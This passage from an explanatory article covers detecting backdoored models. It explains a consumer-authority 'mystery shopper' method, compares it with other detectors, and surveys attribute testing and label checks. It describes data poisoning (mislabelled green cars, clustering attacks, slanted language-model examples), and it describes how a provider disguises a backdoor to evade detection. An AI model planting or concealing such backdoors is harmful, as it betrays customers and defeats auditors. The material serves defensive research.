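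Like Neural Cleanse, SODA looks for an outlier, so it also assumes that most classes are clean. When Berta and colleagues planted a different backdoor in each of the ten classes, SODA again did little better than guessing.

### Ordering a model as a mystery shopper

Berta and colleagues propose a method that compares models instead of searching for a trigger. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority wants to know whether a company secretly adds backdoors when it trains models for customers. The authority orders a model under another name and compares it with models it has trained itself.

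1. The authority chooses a dataset, a network design and a full set of training instructions.
2. It trains a small pool of clean reference models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. It also trains backdoored ones by adding unrelated images to one class. The standard pool has 14 of each.
3. It orders a model from the company with the same data and instructions.
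4. It runs a set of images through two models at a time and measures how much their output scores differ. For each image, it calculates the cosine distance, which is zero if both models give the labels scores in the same proportions. The standard deviation of these distances over all images is the distance between the two models.
5. It scores the suspect model by its median distance from the clean reference models. If the score is above a threshold, the authority classifies the model as backdoored.

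To set the threshold, the authority scores each reference model in the same way and chooses the value that maximises Youden's J:

J = share of backdoored models caught + share of clean models passed − 1

J is 1 if every decision is right and 0 on average for guessing.

Suppose there are four clean reference models, with scores of 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.18, and four backdoored ones, with scores of 0.15, 0.17, 0.24 and 0.30. A threshold of 0.14 catches all four backdoored models and passes three of the four clean ones, so J = 1 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.75. A threshold of 0.20 passes all the clean models but catches only two of the backdoored ones, so J = 0.5. The authority therefore chooses 0.14. If the suspect's distances from the four clean models are 0.12, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.26, its score is their median, 0.20, which is above the threshold, so it fails the test.

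### Results against earlier detectors

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten classes from ImageNet. The researchers made each backdoored CIFAR-10 model by adding a whole group of images, such as fruit and vegetables, from a related collection to one class, such as "horse". They judged each of the 28 models with a threshold calculated from the other 27.

They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which first alters every training image slightly to make it as hard as possible for the model. In the version shown here, each colour value can change by at most 4 on a scale of 255. The table gives J for each detector.

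| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, ordinary training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mystery shopping, with test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Mystery shopping, with generated images | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| ModelDiff | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| SCALE-UP, best of three versions | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
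| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ex-Ray, better of two versions | not reported | not reported | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.14 | not reported | not reported |

The researchers used ModelDiff, an existing measure of the distance between models, within their own procedure. SCALE-UP checks whether a model's answer stays the same when every pixel value is multiplied. K-Arm is a more recent form of trigger inversion. The researchers ran it on each pair of classes separately, so it did not need to find one pattern that works on all images, but it still looks for small triggers and mostly did no better than guessing.

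With 28 models, a J of 0.86 means 26 correct decisions. A J of 0.21 means 17, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six. The advantage over the earlier detectors is therefore convincing, but the benefit of adversarial training is less certain. With test images, adversarial training raised J from 0.86 to 1.00 on both datasets, a difference of two models on each. On Imagenette, stronger adversarial training lowered J back to 0.86. Berta and colleagues recommend adversarial training because it gave better results overall across the many versions they tried.

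The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers chose its distance measure after seeing how all the alternatives performed on some of the same models. The method also did well in further tests on other network designs, where J was between 0.86 and 1.00 with test images. It did worse on faces. With ordinary training, J was 0.50 with test images and 0.07 with generated images, and reached 0.71 at best.

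### A provider who knows the method

A company that knows how the authority measures distance can try to make a backdoored model look clean. Berta and colleagues simulated a company that trains a clean model, then trains the backdoored one to give similar outputs on the clean training images. The backdoor works less reliably as the company puts more weight on similarity.

Ordinary test images are a poor choice against this company, since they closely resemble the images on which it has hidden the difference. The authority needs images that would activate the backdoor, but it doesn't know the trigger. It therefore generates them from the suspect model in two steps. The program looks for an internal representation ĥ that the model confidently assigns to a class y, but that differs from the representation h of a real member of that class. It does this by minimising

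γ cos(h, ĥ) − p_y(ĥ)

where cos measures how similar the two representations are, p_y is the probability the model gives to class y, and γ is 0.1. A second network then generates an image with approximately that representation.

This is also a kind of inversion, but it looks for images far from the normal ones instead of a small change to them. For a model that had learned to call fruit and vegetables "horse", it produced fruit-like images. For a clean model, it should produce no such images for "horse".

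The most realistic test mixed ordinary and disguised backdoors. It used 25 clean and 25 backdoored Imagenette models, 15 of which came from companies trying to avoid detection. With generated images, J averaged 0.68 for pools of 28 reference models and reached 0.72 with all 180. With test images, the corresponding values were 0.39 and 0.48. Ex-Ray and K-Arm scored close to zero.

A J of 0.72 corresponds to 43 correct decisions out of 50, which is too few to support an accusation. Suppose one company in a hundred plants backdoors and the method is wrong 14% of the time for honest and dishonest companies alike. Among 10,000 companies, it would flag 86 of the 100 dishonest ones and 1,386 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 6% of those flagged would be guilty. The authority would have to order more models from a flagged company, preferably for a different task.

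### The need for the data and the training recipe

Unlike most customers, the authority knows exactly what a clean model should have learned from. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a dataset alone can't reveal whether somebody planted a feature therefore doesn't apply to it. But needing this knowledge limits the method to companies that train models to order. A customer who downloads a finished model can't use the method without the original data and instructions, and Berta and colleagues say that it doesn't suit services based on a company's private data. CleanGen has a similar limitation for language models because it needs a trusted second model.

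The test also checks the company's conduct, not the model a particular customer is using. A company that adds backdoors only to models for banks would pass if the authority ordered an image classifier for dog breeds. It could also behave honestly whenever it suspected a test. A failed test doesn't prove there is a backdoor, since a company that saved money by training for less time than agreed might also produce an unusual model. Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about the shortened training as well.

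They estimate that building the reference pool takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The authority can reuse the pool and its threshold for further orders as long as the task remains secret.

More fundamentally, it is unclear whether the method would detect a narrow trigger such as green cars. The experiments added whole classes of unfamiliar images, and many of the backdoored models also assigned other unfamiliar images to the affected class. For CIFAR-10, each added group had 2,500 original training pictures, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker used 27 green cars. A backdoor learned from so few pictures might change the model less than differences in random starting weights do, and no published test covers this.

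### Testing by attribute

A defender without a scanner can look for the failure by measuring accuracy separately for groups such as green cars, red cars and people with glasses. This needs no access to the weights and no assumption about how the backdoor works internally, and it also finds failures that nobody planted.

A few pictures of each attribute are enough to detect a reliable backdoor. Suppose that a clean model misclassifies 5% of cars and a tester shows the suspect model ten green cars. A clean model would make three or more mistakes only about 1% of the time, while a model whose backdoor works on 80% of green cars would almost always make that many. The wrong labels are also useful evidence, because a backdoor produces the same one repeatedly, whereas ordinary mistakes are usually more varied.

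Choosing the attributes is harder. Testing 200 of them with ten pictures each requires 2,000 pictures and would produce about two false alarms, which the tester can check with new pictures. But 200 attributes form 19,900 pairs, which would require 199,000 pictures at ten per pair. Testing every combination is unrealistic, so the tester has to concentrate on those likely to occur where the model will be used, such as umbrellas and boots in the rain. If photographs are scarce, the tester can add the attribute with editing software, as the Chicago team did with sunglasses.

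Detecting small effects takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27%, as CrowdStrike reported for one DeepSeek-R1 prompt, a tester would need roughly 400 answers with the suspected trigger and 400 without it, even if they made no other comparisons. The choice of measure also matters, since AUROC didn't reveal the harm to women in Kulkarni and colleagues' X-ray study. The test labels must also come from someone the attacker couldn't influence.

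### Inspecting labels by group

A defender who has the training data can also check its labels group by group. If an attacker mislabels 27 green cars in a set of 50,000 images, a random check of 1,000 labels has a 58% chance of missing all of them. A defender who sorts the cars by colour would find them after looking at a few dozen pictures.

When the data have no record of colour, age or other attributes, a developer can reuse the clustering step from Jagielski and colleagues' attack as a defence. Suppose the developer has 25,000 images and an attacker adds 60 mislabelled ones to a natural group of 120. The developer sorts all the images into 100 clusters by their internal representations and checks ten from each. If one cluster matches the attacked group, a third of its labels are wrong, so the ten images should include three or four false labels, all for the same class. A random sample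 of 1,000 images, which takes as much checking, would include only two or three of the attacker's labels, mixed with accidental errors.

This calculation assumes that the developer's clusters resemble the attacker's. Jagielski and colleagues' attack became much weaker when the attacker and the developer used different network designs, which suggests that clusters may not match well across networks. Repeating the check with a second network would reduce the risk of splitting the attacked group between several clusters. The clustering network should preferably be trained on other data, since training on the false labels may move the mislabelled images closer to the class they are labelled as.

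For a language model, the equivalent is to collect all training answers about one person or subject and read them together. In Yan and colleagues' attack, a search for "Biden" would have returned mostly slanted examples. This doesn't help if the developer never thinks of the subject. Checking labels also can't find a trigger whose examples are all labeled correctly, such as Khaddaj and colleagues' cats in hats, although a tester could still discover that trigger by adding hats to pictures of dogs.
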